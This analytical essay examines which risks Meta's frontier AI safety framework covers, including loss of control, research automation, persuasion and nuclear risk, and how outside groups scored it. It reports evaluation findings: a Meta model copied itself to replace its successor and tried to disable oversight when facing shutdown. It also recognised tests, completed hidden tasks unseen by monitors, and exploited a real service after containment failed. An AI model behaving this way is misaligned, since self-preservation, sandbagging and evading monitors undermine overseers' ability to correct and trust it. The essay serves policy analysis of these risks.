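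The comparison suggests that by late 2025 most developers thought they could at least name a risk connected with autonomy in a published policy, and several had written thresholds for one. Agreement among most companies doesn't settle which dangers matter most, because companies read and borrow from one another's policies.

### Meta's reply

Meta did not answer these critics individually, but it had given general defences in the 2025 text. It said that the framework had to be "implementable" and that Meta might add outcomes later.

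The defence based on implementation has some force, because staff cannot use a threshold to decide when to stop if nobody can measure the danger. Companies with longer lists of risks have run into this problem. Google DeepMind called its misalignment thresholds "exploratory and intended for illustration only" and did not say how much of that risk it would accept. Stelling and colleagues also scored companies on their plans to show that a model will not cause harm of its own accord, and the median score was 6 percent. Meta could reasonably say that its rivals had named a danger without working out what to do about it.

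But a company can include a danger in its policy before it has finished writing a threshold for it. Magic, a start-up that builds AI for programming, had no detailed tests for its four chosen dangers when it wrote its policy, but it promised to develop them. Once a model answered more than half the questions correctly on LiveCodeBench, a public test of programming skill, Magic would need to have the danger tests ready or halt development until it did.

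Magic's trigger is crude, because a score on programming problems provides little direct evidence about biological weapons, and the company reserved the right to raise the threshold. But under Magic's rule a missing test would hold up the model, whereas at Meta it could keep the danger out of the framework and let the model go ahead. Meta could have adopted a similar rule for a few more dangers without claiming to know how to measure them.

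Meta's second defence was that its list could grow. Meta wrote that new outcomes might even fall in "entirely novel risk domains". It also acknowledged that experts disagreed considerably about how AI would develop and how soon, which is a good reason to keep the list open.

This answers the charge that Meta had fixed its list for good, but not the argument about testability. A danger that experts raised at one of Meta's threat-modelling workshops would still have to meet all four criteria, including the requirement that the scenario can be simulated. Meta would therefore be most likely to add a danger once researchers had learned how to test for it. If models improve faster than the research on tests, the danger arrives before Meta has listed it. Meta also did not say how often it would hold the workshops.

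Meta kept its word about additions when it added loss of control in April 2026, 14 months after the first version. That July, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology and grades AI companies on safety, credited Meta with publishing more detail on how it identifies risks and models threats. Adding loss of control also lends some support to the critics, because it was one of the dangers they had faulted the first version for leaving out.

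### Scoring the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, made the most detailed attempt to measure how well companies choose which risks to cover. They drew up 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each of the 12 companies from 0 to 100 percent on every criterion. One researcher did the scoring for most criteria, another did it for those on governance, and two more checked the results for consistency.

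Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21 percent overall. That put it fourth, behind Anthropic at 34 percent, OpenAI at 33 and G42 at 24, and above the median of 18. The researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework.

In the part of the assessment that deals with identifying risks, Meta scored 23 percent. The calculation behind that figure is informative:

- Known risks, with a weight of 40 percent: Meta scored 25 percent for covering the risks discussed in the literature and 10 percent for explaining what it left out, an average of 17.5.
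- Unknown risks, with a weight of 20 percent: Meta scored zero for looking for new dangers before release.
- Risk modelling, with a weight of 40 percent: Meta scored 41 percent.

The total is 0.4 × 17.5 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 41, or about 23. Roughly 70 percent of Meta's points came from risk modelling, mostly for how well it had described the dangers already on its list. A reader who saw only the total could miss how weak Meta's case for the list was.

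Eight of the 12 companies scored zero on unknown risks according to the researchers' summary, or nine according to their detailed results, and none scored above 10 percent. OpenAI's record suggests that companies could do better. In an earlier version of its policy, OpenAI wrote that its list of risk categories was "almost certainly not exhaustive" and set up a dedicated workstream to find new ones. It later dropped that commitment.

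Meta's zero for finding new kinds of risk before release looks harsh. Stelling and colleagues wrote that Meta had mentioned no procedure for this, but Meta placed its expert workshops, which were meant to do it, in the "anticipate" stage of its process. The researchers instead credited the workshops under the search for new risks after release, where Meta's 63 percent was the highest score of all. They may have wanted something more specific before release, such as a team that explores the finished model with no fixed list of dangers in mind, which Meta did not promise.

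The scores also depend a good deal on who does the scoring and when. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025) used very similar criteria and gave Meta 33 percent, the highest of five companies. Stelling and colleagues later gave it 23 percent and placed it below OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta had not changed its framework in between, so the difference must come from the criteria or the scorers' judgement.

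Changes in ratings over time need similar care. Semafor, a news site, reported that Meta had overtaken Google DeepMind in SaferAI's ratings, although DeepMind had scored twice as high as Meta in October 2024. Publishing a framework surely helped Meta, but SaferAI had also changed its method. In 2024 its researchers looked at everything the companies had published, including research papers, and afterwards they read only the frameworks. AI Lab Watch, which considers a wider range of evidence, gave Meta 5 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent.

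Scores based only on written policies can also mislead, because a company may do more in private than it discloses, or fail to do what it promised. The researchers mention that xAI released Grok 4 without the published test results its policy had promised. They also could not tell from the policies whether a third domain would have made Meta's models safer.

The coverage score has another weakness as evidence against Meta. The researchers compared each company with a checklist of the main risks in the literature, including manipulation, loss of control and automated AI research. Someone who doubts that those risks belong in a framework will not be persuaded by a low score on a checklist that assumes they do.

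Meta's 10 percent for explaining its exclusions is harder to dismiss. Under Stelling and colleagues' rules, a company could leave out any risk on the checklist and still score well if it gave strong reasons, such as published research or the findings of named outside experts. Meta got a little credit for stating general criteria but lost the rest because it never said which criteria each omitted risk failed to meet. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) similarly found that AI developers often don't give reasons for their thresholds, whereas international risk management standards call for organisations to justify their criteria. Meta could have provided this justification in a few paragraphs, without adding any domains.

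## Whether autonomy and AI research automation belonged in the framework

The missing explanation matters most for autonomy and AI research automation. Most other companies listed one of these dangers or a similar one, and Meta mentioned both in the 2025 framework but set no threshold for either. AI research automation means AI systems doing the work of AI researchers, which could speed up AI progress. Autonomy is a concern because a model acting without supervision could end up beyond anyone's control.

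### What Meta wrote about them in 2025

The framework's cyber scenarios included autonomy as a capability that would help a human attacker. Meta called the ability it would test under Cyber 1, the break-in at a well-defended company, "autonomous cyber operations."

Meta's framework mentioned AI research automation in one sentence, about preparing a model for testing. Meta wrote that staff would account for software an attacker might add and for capabilities "such as automated AI R&D" that could lead to further improvements in a model. For example, if a model knew too little biology to help with a weapon but could train a better version of itself, staff would have to consider that ability when they judged its biological risk. Research skill that did not bring a model closer to enabling a cyber, chemical or biological scenario would have no consequences under the framework.

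Meta also named deception as a capability that could make test results unreliable. It treated this as a measurement problem, although a model that can hide its abilities from its developer may also be hard to control.

This treatment follows partly from the definitions that confined the framework to misuse. Meta defined threat modelling as the study of how "threat actors could leverage frontier AI" to cause a catastrophe. If a company told a model to cut its server costs and the model switched off the security logs to save computing power, there would be no attacker whose skill and money Meta's staff could assess. They would therefore have no scenario to simulate and no threshold to apply.

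The "uniquely enable" test also suits an attacker's plan better than a model's own actions. A model's escape always requires that model, so the test would not separate serious cases from minor ones.

In April 2026, Meta redefined threat modelling as the study of how frontier AI could contribute to an outcome, and wrote that scenarios would describe threat actors only "as relevant". This allowed scenarios in which an AI system itself causes harm. The old definition was less of an obstacle to covering research automation, because attackers could use a model's research skill to build a more dangerous model.

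### Applying the four criteria

Meta published no assessment of either danger against its criteria, so the verdicts in this table are inferences from its 2025 wording.

| Criterion | AI research automation | An AI system escaping control |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Passes, if simulating one step is enough | Disputed |
| Catastrophic | Fails on its own; passes only with a later harm | Disputed |
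| Net new | Passes | Passes |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Disputed | Passes |

Research automation could plausibly lead to a disaster. A model might take over the work of a company's researchers, and new abilities might then appear faster than staff can test for them. The company could release a model without knowing that it can help someone make a weapon. Testers can simulate the first step by giving the model research tasks. They would struggle to simulate the rest, but Meta asked only for a scenario somewhere along the pathway.

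Testers can also simulate an escape by putting a model in an imitation company network and watching whether it copies itself to another computer. People dispute what the result means because testers usually give the model a goal and a reason to resist being shut down. Someone can accept that the model escaped in the test and still doubt that it would ever try to in ordinary use.

Neither danger is always catastrophic. Research automation harms nobody by itself, and Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* says that faster AI progress could equally bring better safety tests and defences. A weak model that escaped might do no more than copy itself to a rented server and stay there until the rental ended. An escape becomes a catastrophe only if the model can do large-scale damage and nobody can stop it first.

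Loss of control over autonomous AI and the automation of AI research both met the "net new" criterion in February 2025, because no AI system had permanently escaped human control or could replace a company's research staff. Research automation might still have failed to meet the criterion because of risk creep, in which each small step looks minor compared with existing AI tools. Meta removed that problem in April 2026 by comparing each outcome with what people could do without general-purpose AI.

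Escape meets the last criterion almost by definition, because the April 2026 version counts a situation as loss of control only if people "cannot feasibly regain" the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down the system. It is less clear whether research automation meets it. Faster progress builds up over months, and a company could in principle switch off its automated researchers, which makes the problem look fixable. But a company may not be willing to stop while its competitors carry on, and nobody can take back a discovery once it has spread.

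Under the four criteria, Meta could therefore reasonably leave out research automation as a catastrophe in itself. Its case for leaving out escape is much weaker, because there are serious grounds for thinking escape meets all four. The definition of threat modelling better explains that omission, though Meta has not confirmed this.

### A means to other harms or a domain of its own

The argument for treating research automation as a means is that it does harm only through something else, such as a cyberattack or an engineered disease. A company that tests every new model for those dangers will find them however the model acquired its abilities. A separate threshold for research automation might count the same risk twice, and could restrict a model whose only unusual skill was doing useful research.

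Risk thresholds work only while the company can test its models as fast as AI improves. Suppose a developer tests every six months, and automated researchers then triple the pace of progress. Eighteen months' worth of ordinary progress would accumulate between tests, and the developer would have to test every two months to keep the old margin of safety. A threshold for biological weapons gives no protection between tests, because nobody is checking whether a model has crossed it.

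Research automation could also improve many abilities at once, including some for which Meta had written no scenario. Its first user would probably be the developer. Meta designed its 2025 tests around the planned release and the attackers who might then obtain the model, but an automated researcher could change the pace of work inside the company long before any release.

Research automation is a means to other harms, but it can also weaken the tests meant to catch them, which is a good reason to give it its own threshold. Crossing that threshold would mainly require staff to test more often and more thoroughly, and need not stop development.

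### How loss of control entered in 2026

By April 2026, Meta had found a way to write outcomes for loss of control. It did not try to list the disasters that an uncontrolled system might cause, many of which it considered impossible to foresee. It took the failure of a control mechanism as the outcome instead, and chose two such failures:

- **Loss of the ability to evaluate a model's safety before deployment.** This could happen because AI development outpaces the company's testing, or because a model's behaviour in tests consistently fails to predict its behaviour in use.
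- **Loss of the ability to monitor a model in operation.** This could happen because the model disables or corrupts the monitoring system, or because it adapts its behaviour to avoid detection.

The framework thus included research automation as a way testing could fail, rather than as a separate domain. But Meta did adopt the argument about timing, which is the strongest reason to give research automation its own threshold.

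Meta explained its choice of mechanisms in the Muse Spark report. Its staff had sorted the routes to losing control into three groups: gradual erosion of oversight, undetected misalignment and rapid growth in capability. They concluded that safety tests before release and automated monitoring afterwards were "critical chokepoints" on many of these routes.

Meta kept its four criteria, but the new outcomes fit them awkwardly. A broken monitor is not devastating by itself, and the damage might come much later or not at all. Meta therefore assumed, in a footnote, that catastrophic harm "would eventually materialize" if an AI system ceased to perform as intended. It could have made the same assumption in 2025, which suggests that the criteria were not the main obstacle then. However, Meta credited the two outcomes to internal research and threat modelling, so its understanding may have improved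 in between.

The April 2026 version still has no threshold for literal escape. Meta discussed models that copy their own weights to another computer, acquire money or computing power, or replicate themselves, but placed these among "emerging" outcomes that it could not yet assess rigorously. It put the gradual loss of people's ability to supervise AI in the same group. The objection about testability therefore applies to this version too, though Meta had now named the dangers it could not measure.

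### The two-hour checkpoint and the stricter test

Meta tests for research automation in two stages. A model reaches the "capability checkpoint" if it can autonomously and consistently complete software engineering tasks that would take a professional familiar with such work two hours or more. If a model reaches none of the loss-of-control checkpoints, Meta rates it "moderate or lower" and does not require specific safeguards against loss of control.

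A model that reaches a checkpoint undergoes harder tests. For research automation, Meta asks whether the model can do the work of a senior research engineer who improves AI capabilities at Meta, or whether AI progress has sped up substantially. As evidence of faster progress, Meta would look for models that reach the top of new public benchmarks within six months of publication. This would have to happen in several fields, such as mathematics and science, and on at least two recent benchmarks in each field within 18 months.

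The benchmark measure gives a late warning, because the pattern appears only after progress has sped up. The research tasks could warn earlier. If a model passes the harder tests, staff do more threat modelling and prepare safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. They then decide whether the risk is high or critical.

For the other outcome, Meta tests whether a model can pursue a hidden task alongside its assigned one without the monitoring system noticing.

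### Results for the Muse models

Muse Spark, released in April 2026, was the first model Meta assessed for loss of control under the new version. Muse Spark 1.1 followed in July. Meta rated both "moderate or lower" in this domain, as it did Muse Spark Contemplating, a variant that coordinates several AI agents. The main results come from the Muse Spark report and Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026).

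| Test | Muse Spark | Muse Spark 1.1 | Meta's reference point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software tasks that take a person over an hour | 42.9% | 24 of 42 tasks (57%) | About 50% |
| Research tasks on which the model beat the best published human result | 5 of 20 | 7 of 20 | None stated |
| Assigned and hidden tasks both completed, with a monitor that reads the model's reasoning | Under 2% | 6.8% | 60% |
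| Harmful actions when a model's goal or survival is at stake | 47.7% | 1.1% | At most 50% |
| Honesty under pressure | 89.1% | 95.7% | At least 40% |

Meta tested Muse Spark on coding tasks of over one hour, although the checkpoint specifies two hours. A model that falls short on the easier tasks would very probably fall short on the harder ones, so the substitution does little to weaken Meta's conclusion. The Muse Spark report also covers 30 machine-learning contests in which the model competed against past human results. It earned a medal in 15.8 percent of its attempts, compared with a reference point of 60 percent. It had up to 24 hours for each contest but submitted its work after less than four hours on average.

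Apollo Research, an outside organisation, tested Muse Spark in a scenario where the model learned that its developers planned to shut it down and replace it with a successor. When the testers strongly prompted it to achieve its goal, it often copied itself to the successor's server and replaced the successor. It also tried to disable oversight at what Meta called "significant rates". Meta argued that the scenarios were too simple and artificial to reveal much about real-world risk.

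In another test, Muse Spark was less inclined to choose high-risk actions than other leading models. The University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model* describes the test, PropensityBench, which has 5,874 scenarios, including some on "self-proliferation", in which a model spreads itself. This finding and Apollo Research's can both be right, because Apollo set out to give the model a strong incentive to misbehave.

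Apollo Research also found that Muse Spark recognised when it was being tested more often than any other model Apollo had studied. This is relevant to one of Meta's own scenarios, in which test results fail to predict behaviour in use. Meta followed up and found evidence that this recognition affected behaviour in three of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or release decisions. It also compared the model's chemistry and biology scores with the trend for similar models and saw no sign of deliberate underperformance. Meta conceded that a sufficiently capable model could make the whole evaluation look credible, and that behavioural tests alone could not rule this out.

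In July, Muse Spark 1.1 crossed the reference point for coding. Meta counted a task as solved if the model succeeded at least once, a looser standard than the checkpoint's "consistently", so it began the deeper testing earlier than its own wording required. Meta found that the model could not reliably run the main tasks of AI research over a sustained period. Passing a checkpoint should lead to further testing, as it did here, rather than directly to a restriction.

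The fall in harmful actions from 47.7 to 1.1 percent could reflect better conduct, better recognition of tests or both. Muse Spark 1.1 indicated in about 79 percent of those runs that it recognised a test, and its behaviour in them differed significantly from that in the others. The fall matters more for this model because outside developers can connect it to their own tools.

The AI Incident Database's *Muse Spark 1.1* page lists an incident dated 5 August 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation that Meta ran with the firm Irregular. An error in setting up the test environment reportedly gave one of Meta's models access to the internet, and the model then exploited a security flaw in a real company's service. This was a failure of containment, one of the controls for which Meta had written no threshold. Although it resulted from human error rather than a planned escape, it showed that a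 model can cross the boundary of a test without any hidden aim.

Meta's models have kept improving at the skill that the checkpoint measures. In September, Meta released Muse Spark 1.3, which has better coding and agentic abilities, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). Tenten's *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4* (2026) reports that it scored 75.4 percent on DeepSWE, a test of long software engineering tasks.

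The leading models across the industry are now well past the two-hour mark. Globaia's *Artificial Intelligence Observatory* reports that AI agents can complete, without help, work that would take a skilled person about 17 hours, and that this figure doubles every four months. Three doublings take two hours to 16, so at that pace agents would have passed two hours about a year earlier. The comparison is rough because Meta requires consistent success, which the 17-hour figure may not reflect. Even so, Meta probably set its checkpoint at a level that the best models had already reached.

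A low pass mark on the first test is safe as long as the next test is sound, because it sends more models on to that test. But nearly every leading model would now pass the first test, so Meta's rating for research automation depends almost entirely on the stricter one, for which Meta published no pass mark.

### Why Meta widened the framework

Meta has publicly given one reason for the change. It wrote in its April 2026 announcement that, as models become more advanced, it was evaluating "how they perform when given greater autonomy" and whether the controls on that behaviour worked. The timing fits this explanation. Fortune (2026) reported Meta's account that it had spent nine months rebuilding its AI technology before Muse Spark, and the new model could reason through problems and use tools.

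Growing capability made the subject more pressing, but it does not explain why Meta left it out before. Meta had written in 2025 that its listed outcomes did "not reflect current capabilities" of its models, so the framework could cover dangers those models did not yet pose. Muse Spark fell short of the thresholds for loss of control, so Meta added that domain in anticipation. It could have done so 14 months earlier, as several rivals had.

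A change of leadership is another possible cause. FlowVideo's *Meta's Post-Llama Era Begins* says that Meta created Meta Superintelligence Labs and appointed Alexandr Wang chief AI officer in June 2025. The April 2026 version of the framework gives the chief AI officer and a director of alignment and risk authority over risk ratings and releases, while the 2025 version mentioned only "a leadership team". The new lab's staff, including an alignment team, wrote the Muse Spark report. People who work on alignment are more likely to regard loss of control as a central risk, but this evidence is circumstantial, and Meta has not said that its new managers prompted the change.

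The legal explanation has firmer support in the text. California's SB 53, the law on published frameworks, took effect in January 2026, and its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading the control of its developer or user. Several details in the April 2026 version closely match the law. Meta adopted the same threshold of 10^26 computing operations for a frontier model, promised to give authorities summaries of the risks from internal use, and set up protected channels for employees to report dangers. The section on physical machinery also refers to AI acting with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", a phrase that also appears in the statute.

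These parallels make it very likely that Meta's staff had the law in mind when they revised the framework, but they do not prove that the law led Meta to add the new domain. SB 53 does not require a threshold for AI research automation, and Meta went well beyond the statute in designing tests for it. Meta also set no thresholds for nuclear and radiological weapons, although the law's definition covers them.

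The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a weaker candidate because Meta publicly declined to sign it. Meta's revised framework also still had no domain for harmful manipulation, one of the four risks that developers of the most capable models should assess under the code. However, the code matches the new domain better than SB 53 does, since it includes loss of control among the four risks and lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities to consider. The EU's AI Act requires developers to assess systemic risks whether or not they sign, so Meta may have used the code as a guide to what regulators would expect.

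In the April 2026 version, Meta referred to evolving regulatory requirements but did not name SB 53 or the EU code. The causes could easily have worked together, with the law setting a date, new staff writing the tests and better models making the work urgent. Meta's move towards closed models in the same period may also have contributed. Meta promised in that version to justify each modification in the change log, but for loss of control it recorded only the addition.

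## Whether persuasion and nuclear risk belonged in the framework

Meta devoted one sentence of the 2025 framework to AI research automation and none to persuasion or nuclear weapons, and it gave no specific reason for leaving out either of the last two. In April 2026 Meta explained why it still had no threshold for nuclear risk, but again did not address persuasion. Any explanation of why persuasion was left out is therefore an inference, whereas readers can compare Meta's stated reason on nuclear risk with how it treated chemical and biological weapons.

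### Why Meta may have left out persuasion

Persuasion risk is the risk that someone uses an AI model to change what large numbers of people believe or do. Researchers often call this "manipulation" when the model deceives people or exploits their weaknesses instead of giving them reasons. The feared results range from a stolen election to mass violence.

Meta most likely left out persuasion because it does not meet two of the company's four criteria. One requires an outcome to be "net new", meaning impossible with existing tools. Governments, parties and advertisers ran mass influence campaigns long before language models existed, so a foreign state that sways an election with false stories would not be doing anything new. The other requires harm to be immediate or irreversible. Opinions usually shift over weeks or months, which gives journalists and officials time to respond, and voters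 can often reverse a bad result at the next election.

A remark in the April 2026 version supports this reading. Meta wrote that some catastrophic harms may fail the criteria because they "unfold gradually" or people can partly remedy them, and that it deals with these through "other safety and integrity processes". Meta did not name these harms, but it usually uses "integrity" for its work against fake accounts, scams and false information on its social networks, so persuasion fits the description well.

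Meta thus conceded that a harm can be catastrophic and still fall outside the framework. Meta has promised not to release a model that reaches the high threshold for biological weapons until it has reduced the risk, but the framework has no such rule for a model with an equally alarming ability to manipulate people. Meta's integrity staff can remove fake accounts from Facebook, but they can't police a rival network or a private chat on another company's app.

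Some outcomes that involve persuasion could also meet the two criteria. A campaign that once needed a government's budget could count as "net new" if a small group could run it. Some consequences of persuasion are permanent. A false report might set off killings before anyone corrects it, and leaders who gained power through manipulation might abolish the next election.

### Fraud as a test of consistency

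Meta did include one danger that depends on winning people's trust. In Cyber 3, the outcome about large-scale fraud, a model "grooms" victims through long conversations before taking their money. A political manipulator could use much the same skills. The table compares fraud and political manipulation under Meta's 2025 criteria. The entries are inferences, since Meta published no such assessment.

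| Criterion | Automated fraud (included) | Automated political manipulation (omitted) |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Testers can follow a scam from the first message to the payment | Testers can simulate the conversation, but the path from there to a disaster is uncertain |
| Catastrophic | Losses add up in money | Depends on what people do after they change their minds |
| Net new | An old crime, new only in its automation and low price | An old practice that could become new in the same way |
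| Instantaneous or irremediable | Slow, but victims may never recover the money | Slow, with some consequences that people can reverse and others they cannot |

Neither of the criteria that best explain why Meta left out persuasion clearly separates it from fraud, which the framework covers. Fraud is as old as propaganda, and Meta could have written a similar scenario in which a model runs an entire influence campaign for much less than a commercial operator charges. Both also work slowly, so speed does not distinguish them.

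The better argument for treating scams and influence campaigns differently concerns the "plausible" and "catastrophic" criteria. A scam has a clear end point, and investigators can count the victims and add up their losses. An influence campaign is catastrophic only if many people change their minds and their resulting actions add up to a disaster that would not otherwise have happened. Each of these steps is hard to measure, and testers cannot reproduce an outcome such as a civil war.

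Fraud is also illegal, whereas campaigners, doctors and advertisers persuade people lawfully. A threshold based on persuasive skill alone might restrict a model that is good at convincing smokers to quit. Meta had a similar worry about restricting a model for chemical knowledge that most people use harmlessly. A scenario about a covert campaign with fake identities would avoid much of the problem, just as Meta's chemical weapons scenarios focus on attackers rather than on chemists in general.

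Meta's 2026 revision of Cyber 3 made its description of fraud overlap even more with political manipulation. Meta added extortion to the outcome, and included choosing victims and creating false personalities among the stages a model might automate. One new example capability is creating and running tens of thousands of realistic accounts on several social media platforms without detection, which an influence operation would also need.

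Meta planned to test for Cyber 3 by studying how scammers work, finding the stages that hold them back most, and measuring whether a model could remove those obstacles. If winning a victim's trust were one of those stages, Meta would have to measure persuasion. It would then have evidence of a model's ability to manipulate people but would apply it only to fraud, extortion and scams. A model that passed the fraud test could still help someone incite violence, and the framework would not require Meta to check for that.

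### What experiments on persuasion have found

Whether persuasion belongs in a policy on catastrophes depends partly on how persuasive models are. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments, which tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model that was trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared their answers with those of people who had no such conversation.

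When the researchers combined the techniques that worked best, the model shifted people's views by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among those who had disagreed at the start. Extra training for persuasion increased a model's effect by up to 51 percent, and better instructions by up to 27 percent. Tailoring the argument to the individual added little. The most persuasive models used many factual claims, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

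In follow-up surveys a month later, between 36 and 42 percent of the original effect remained. If the largest average effect, 15.9 points, faded by the same proportion, about 6 points would be left.

After training for persuasion, one of Meta's small Llama models, which anyone could download, was about as persuasive as GPT-4o, a much larger model from OpenAI. A developer that tests only the model it releases could therefore underestimate how persuasive other people can make it.

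Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) studied real elections in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*. Before the 2024 American presidential election, 2,306 people talked to a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Harris model moved 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while Harris supporters who talked to the pro-Trump model moved about 1.5 points towards him. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland produced larger effects of around 10 points.

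These effects are large for a single conversation, but they are effects on opinions. The participants had agreed to take part and paid attention to the model, while most people pay little attention to a stranger's political messages. In a real campaign, people would also hear from the other side, possibly through an equally persuasive model.

Suppose 10 million people vote in an election, a campaign gets 1 million of them to talk to its model, and 3 percent of those switch to its side. Those 30,000 switched votes would change the margin by 60,000, or 0.6 percent of all votes. That could decide a very close election, which would be a serious harm to democracy. It would be a catastrophe in Meta's sense only if the winner then did something devastating that the loser would not have done.

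So the experiments show that models can influence people at scale, which strengthens the case for testing models for persuasion, but they don't show how that influence could lead to mass death or comparable destruction. A critic can reply that no ethical experiment could show this, because researchers would have to try to cause serious harm, such as a riot.

Google DeepMind (2026) tried to measure something closer to real harm by testing behaviour as well as attitudes. Its researchers recorded participants' beliefs and then randomly assigned them to one of three groups. One group used material without AI, and the other two talked to a model with or without explicit steering. The researchers then measured attitudes again and gave participants a chance to act on what they had heard. They also distinguished a model's efficacy, meaning how well its manipulation works, from its propensity to manipulate.

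Distinguishing models that manipulate people effectively on request from models that manipulate them without being asked is useful for setting thresholds. Meta's 2025 definitions could cover the first kind, as a tool for an attacker, but would not have covered the second.

### Two opposite decisions by Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind added a separate threshold for manipulation in September 2025, seven months after Meta published its framework. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced the change as part of expanding the company's risk domains. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the new category covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. A company representative told Axios that Google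 DeepMind was tracking this ability with new tests, including some with human participants.

Google kept the domain when it revised its policy in April 2026. The *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists harmful manipulation with cyberattacks and weapons as a form of misuse, and describes it as a risk that "could reasonably result in large scale harm". Google chose the domains where early research suggested that future models were most likely to create severe risks. That standard is looser than Meta's because it does not require the harm to be sudden or beyond repair, so a slow change in public opinion could qualify.

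Google lists manipulation as a danger but has not solved the problem of measuring it, and Google DeepMind calls its manipulation threshold "exploratory". In April 2026 Google introduced a lower tier of thresholds for weapons and for AI research and misalignment, but not for manipulation. The tier is meant to catch significant risks before they become severe. Google said it might add more thresholds as its understanding of the threats developed.

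OpenAI tracked persuasion in the first version of its Preparedness Framework in 2023 but removed it in April 2025, two months after Meta published a framework without it. OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through its Model Spec, which publicly describes how its models should behave, and by restricting political campaigning and investigating misuse.

OpenAI used very similar criteria and also left out persuasion, which makes the inference about Meta more credible and undermines the idea that the omission was peculiar to Meta. But OpenAI told readers, in about a sentence, that it had moved the subject and where. Meta made only a general remark about gradual harms, and not until 2026, so readers had to guess that it applied to persuasion.

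Meta had a defensible reason to leave persuasion out of a policy limited to sudden or irreversible catastrophes. But the policy includes fraud, which is also a slow, familiar form of deception, and this weakens Meta's case. Meta could have written a narrow scenario about automated influence operations about as easily as it wrote Cyber 3, the fraud scenario, though it would have been much harder to connect to a measurable disaster.

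### The argument that materials are the bottleneck

In April 2026, Meta gave a reason for excluding nuclear weapons, writing that "materials access is a strong bottleneck to nuclear risk", as opposed to the expert information that a model could supply. Meta may not have excluded them in 2025 for the same reason. It did not list the renamed framework's risk domains when it announced Muse Spark Open in October, so its position may also have changed since April.

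The argument is that a nuclear weapon requires special materials that are very hard to produce and that governments guard closely. A terrorist group that learned everything it needed to know from a chatbot would still lack the materials. Meta had relied on remaining barriers of this kind in the 2025 framework.

This argument is strong for small groups, but chemical and biological weapons face physical barriers too. In 2025 Meta treated an attacker's access to "restricted materials, or lab facilities" as something it might consider during an assessment. It later treated such a barrier as a reason not to have a threshold for nuclear weapons.

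The difference between biological and nuclear risk could be one of degree, but still large. Suppose an attacker needs both knowledge and materials, and the chances of getting each are independent. The chance of getting the materials is 20 percent for a biological weapon and 0.1 percent for a nuclear one. If a model raises the chance of getting the knowledge from 10 to 50 percent, the chance of getting both rises from 2 to 10 percent for a biological weapon and from 0.01 to 0.05 percent for a nuclear one.

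| | Chance of success without the model | Chance with the model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapon | 2% | 10% | 8 percentage points |
| Nuclear weapon | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.04 percentage points |

The model multiplies both risks by five, but it adds 200 times as much to the biological risk as to the nuclear one. On these invented figures, a company with limited staff should work on biology first. The nuclear risk would deserve equal attention only if a nuclear attack did 200 times as much damage as a biological one. The materials argument therefore supports giving nuclear risk a lower priority, but whether it supports leaving the risk out depends on numbers that Meta did not publish.

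Google's threshold for weapons, as quoted by METR, is met when a model gives attackers with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional "expected harm at severe scale". Under this threshold, Google can treat scarce materials as lowering the expected harm of a nuclear attack without excluding nuclear attacks from consideration.

Materials are much less of a bottleneck for governments. A state that has them, or the industry to make them, could still be held back by a lack of expertise and information. In CB 3, Meta asked whether a model could speed up a well-resourced biological programme, but it wrote no equivalent question about a nuclear one. By contrast, Anthropic's higher threshold for weapons covers help to "moderately resourced state programs", according to METR.

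Meta also recognized that a model might help someone obtain a weapon, since one of its CB 2 scenarios includes the ability to "procure" a biological agent. If a model can help with that, access to materials depends partly on access to information. Nuclear materials are much more tightly controlled, so a model's help might make no practical difference, but Meta would need to examine whether that is true before assuming it.

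Radiological weapons need a separate argument. They spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, and hospitals and industry use radioactive sources, so the barrier is lower than for nuclear weapons. Meta put radiological and nuclear risks under one heading but mentioned the bottleneck only for nuclear risk. It could have argued, but did not, that a radiological attack would probably kill far fewer people and so might fail the "catastrophic" criterion.

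Other companies' lists do not prove that Meta was wrong. Microsoft's CBRN threshold, as METR quotes it, applies the same levels of assistance to all four kinds of weapon, but a company can use the term CBRN and still spend nearly all its testing effort on biology. OpenAI made a choice closer to Meta's in April 2025. It put nuclear and radiological risk in a "research category", which it would study without setting the thresholds it used for its main categories.

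### Testing for secret knowledge

In 2026, Meta gave a second reason, listing nuclear and radiological risk among the subjects for which evaluation methods were still "too nascent" to use in the framework. This is in tension with the first reason. If scarce materials keep the risk low regardless of a model's knowledge, Meta does not need a good test of that knowledge, and needing one would imply that Meta cannot yet be sure the risk is low.

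Secrecy makes it unusually difficult for a private company to test AI models for nuclear risk. Under the US Atomic Energy Act, information about how to design and make nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone produces it, unless the government decides otherwise. The rule can apply to people who have never worked for the government.

To test a model's knowledge, a company needs questions, correct answers and someone able to mark the replies. For biology it can hire university scientists, who work largely from published research. The people best qualified to mark answers about nuclear weapons usually have security clearances and are not allowed to share what they know. A company working alone can test a model on public physics, but a high score would be weak evidence that the model can go beyond what is public.

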